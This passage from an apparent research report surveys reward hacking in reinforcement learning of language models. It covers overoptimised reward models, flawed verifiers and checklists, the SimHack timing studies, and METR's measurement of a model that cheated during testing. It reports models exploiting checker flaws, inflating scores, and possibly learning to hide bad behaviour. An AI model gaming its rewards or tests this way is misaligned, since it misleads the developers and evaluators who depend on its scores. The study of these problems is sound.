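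They tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, but √ln *M* rises by only about 40%. ln *M*, which fitted almost as well in several tests, roughly doubles. Either way, returns from extra comparisons shrink quickly, which supports the defender's view that human feedback for a long run would become too expensive.

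But Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which answers are good, and they leave for future work the case where comparisons adapt to earlier results. In their experiments, they also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and used no human judges. The commenter proposed continuing to ask people about the current model's outputs, so this result doesn't refute the proposal.

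### The replies made in 2023

Gao and colleagues offer a way to estimate what that proposal could achieve. If developers divide a run into *k* equal parts and train a fresh reward model for each, the formula predicts that the final gold score will rise by β*d* ln *k*. In the example above, four reward models would raise the score at *d* = 10 from 0.79 to 6.33. The prediction assumes that each new reward model works as well on the current outputs as the first did on the original ones. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail when the parts become too short.

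Each new reward model also needs new judgements. In one experiment, training a reward model on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, while collecting four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The human work a run needs depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. The thousand-step run from the start of this report would produce about 8 million rollouts. At one minute each, 68 people would need a year to score them all, which a large company could afford. The 100,000-step version would need about 6,800 people for a year. If each answer takes an hour of an expert's time, even the thousand-step run would need about 4,100 experts for a year. A reward model greatly reduces these numbers, because people then judge only a sample. Still, Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer, and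 that judges may need help from a model once tasks approach expert difficulty.

Both sides thought that the KL penalty might help. In the 2022 experiments, it had about the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model from moving past the peak, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep the gold score from falling without making a long run more useful. A strong penalty also makes it hard, as the earlier KL calculation showed, to raise the probability of very rare answers, which a new ability might require.

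The commenter also hoped that larger models would keep needing less human feedback, a trend that developers have a commercial reason to continue. The defender replied that teaching a model a new ability takes far more samples than finding one it already has. The defender also feared that a reward model might not generalise from corrections, so people would have to find and correct most exploits one by one. For instance, training image and text systems on known attacks had made them more robust but had not made them safe from new attacks.

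Some evidence supports the rejoinder. In the controlled experiments described earlier, a model settled on a familiar style of solution within one pass through its training problems, while new shortcuts in the letter grammar took thousands of iterations. But those experiments used automatic scores, so they don't show how many human judgements a new ability would need. The 2022 results on model size are mixed. Larger reward models generally learned faster from extra comparisons. But policies (the models being trained) with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

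The two also disagreed about how much a hacked reward model would matter. The commenter expected the damage to be benign and to show up early, as a less useful product that developers would want to fix. The defender worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could build it into the model, and that later corrections might only teach the model to hide it better.

### Exact checks and incomplete ones

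RLVR has no learned judge to exploit, so a run can continue as long as the problems remain useful. But according to Yang and colleagues, no exact check exists for creative writing, open-ended questions or many tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Developers still rely on learned judges for these.

Even in programming, tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses what happens when a checker wrongly accepts some answers. Training rewards every accepted answer equally, whether it is correct or exploits a flaw. In the paper's simulations, two models began with the same acceptance rate and the same share of exploits among the accepted answers. One soon became less accurate, while the other showed no hacking in the period simulated. The difference came from how the rejected answers related to the accepted ones, which developers could not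 see from the starting rates.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports similar variation across 325 real training runs on programming problems whose scoring had a known flaw. It records the step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the flaw. A model that exploited the flaw more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The timing also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

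More rollouts per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. This follows from the waiting-time calculation, which applies to exploits as well as to correct solutions. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 rollouts, a run with 256 rollouts per step will find it after about 39 steps on average, and a run with 1,024 per step after about 10. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems then all came at the end, when correct answers were too rare to compete with the exploit. More rollouts per problem and easy-to-hard ordering are two of the main ways to help a model reach its first success on a hard problem, so developers who want faster learning may have to accept a higher risk of hacking.

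The order of the problems can also delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to pick four promising orders. In real runs, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6% later with these than with four ordinary orders. However, all their runs used small models and flaws the researchers already knew about. Citing Anthropic, they say developers have reported new flaws appearing faster than people could filter or fix them.

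Checklists fall between an exact check and a general impression of quality. A language model marks an answer against a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a certain warning sign. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion weights on such checklists, with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. They then had three leading models from different companies check the marks.

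When the model trained on medical questions with the weak judge, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% without an upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

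Using a stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete checklist. When the three leading models compared answers without the checklist, they rated the original model's answers above those of the model trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Is the length of the run to blame?

None of these studies isolates run length as the cause of reward hacking. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score fell as training continued, but the model was also moving further from its starting point. When a KL penalty held that distance steady, the gold score levelled off too, so distance explains the fall better than the number of steps. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same settings for the runs with each judge, and only the run with the weak judge deteriorated.

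*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It extended runs on an easy set of programming problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the rate of hacking stayed almost unchanged. Hacking had probably settled by step 400, so the result provides little evidence about runs that are still finding new solutions.

*ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts and doubled the usual run to 2,000 steps. The training reward and an independent judge's score rose together, apart from a slight dip in the judge's score (from 3.6 to 3.5) after step 1,500. A long run therefore doesn't have to end in reward hacking. It gives a model more chances to find a flaw, but whether and how quickly the model finds one also depends on the scorer, the problems and the number of rollouts.

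### What a rising score can mean

Hacking also makes it harder to tell new abilities from elicited ones, because it can raise the score without either. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming problems, and the tests wrongly accept 5% of its failures. Its measured score is 33.5%. If training teaches it nothing about programming but raises the share of accepted failures to 60%, the score rises to 72%, which would look like a large capability gain on a chart.

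A flawed checker can also hide real gains from training. If it wrongly accepts 1% of a base model's attempts at a problem the model can't solve, there is a 92% chance that the problem will count as solved within 256 attempts. When a trained model later learns to solve it properly, researchers will mistake the new ability for elicitation. Comparisons before and after training therefore need a second scorer that was not used in training, and both models' successes need checking.

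With the strongest models, the second scorer may not settle the matter either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

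| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and its other evidence suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Leaving out the attempts with cheating did not give a more reliable figure, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The result also doesn't show that long reinforcement learning caused the cheating, which happened during testing. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often the model cheats.
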